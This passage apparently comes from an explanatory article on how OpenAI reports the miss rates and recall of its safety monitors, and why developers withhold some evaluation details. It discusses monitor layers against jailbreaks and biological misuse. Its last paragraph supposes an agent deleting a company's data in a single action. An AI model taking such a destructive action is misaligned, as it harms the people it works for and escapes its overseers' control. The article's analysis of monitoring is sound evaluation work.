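None of the figures in the table is an input-conditional guarantee. The separate results for biology and cybersecurity are a step towards group-conditional guarantees. Readers could calculate a limit on the miss rate for each group if they knew how many cases it contained.

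### Why developers publish less than readers need

OpenAI says it switched to harder cases in its tests of model behaviour because recent models did so well on the older cases that those no longer showed much progress. It warns that the resulting error rates don't represent average traffic. Engineers often need to know which of two monitors is better, and testing both on the same hard cases can show this.

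Comparisons across system cards are less reliable. OpenAI notes that its policies, graders and data change over time, so the rise from 83.8% recall for ChatGPT agent's reasoning model to 94.8% for GPT-5.6's biology monitor doesn't establish that the monitor improved. The 94.8% figure is also for a whole two-stage system and was measured on a different set of cases.

Another reason is that publishing some details could help attackers. OpenAI describes its account of ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards as a public summary of an internal report that contains more of these details. The argument is strong for miss rates broken down by type of attack, since these would show attackers which types to try first.

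The security argument for withholding details is much weaker for the number of test cases, because knowing that a test contained 309 conversations doesn't help anyone evade the monitor. OpenAI also publishes confidence intervals for how often Astra itself refuses known jailbreaks. For cybersecurity the rate is 91.5%, with a 95% interval from 88.4% to 94.4%, and readers can't learn anything about the attacks from the interval. Developers can share more sensitive details confidentially, as OpenAI did when it gave AISI access to its exact policy wording and its monitor's reasoning.

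Developers also argue that no single monitor has to be perfect. OpenAI expects that someone trying to build a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over weeks or months. It is therefore less concerned about one reply getting past one layer, because the model's refusals, other monitors and account bans could still stop the attacker. On this view, what matters is the chance that an attacker gets enough help before losing access. Estimating that chance would require knowing how often the layers fail together and how quickly OpenAI bans accounts, as well as the monitor's recall.

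The argument works less well for misbehaving agents. An agent may delete a company's data in a single action, and a later flag can't bring the data back. OpenAI says it relies mainly on training the model to behave well and treats the monitor as an additional layer. To know how much the monitor adds, a customer would need its miss rate on harmful actions in their own kind of work, counting flags that come too late as misses.
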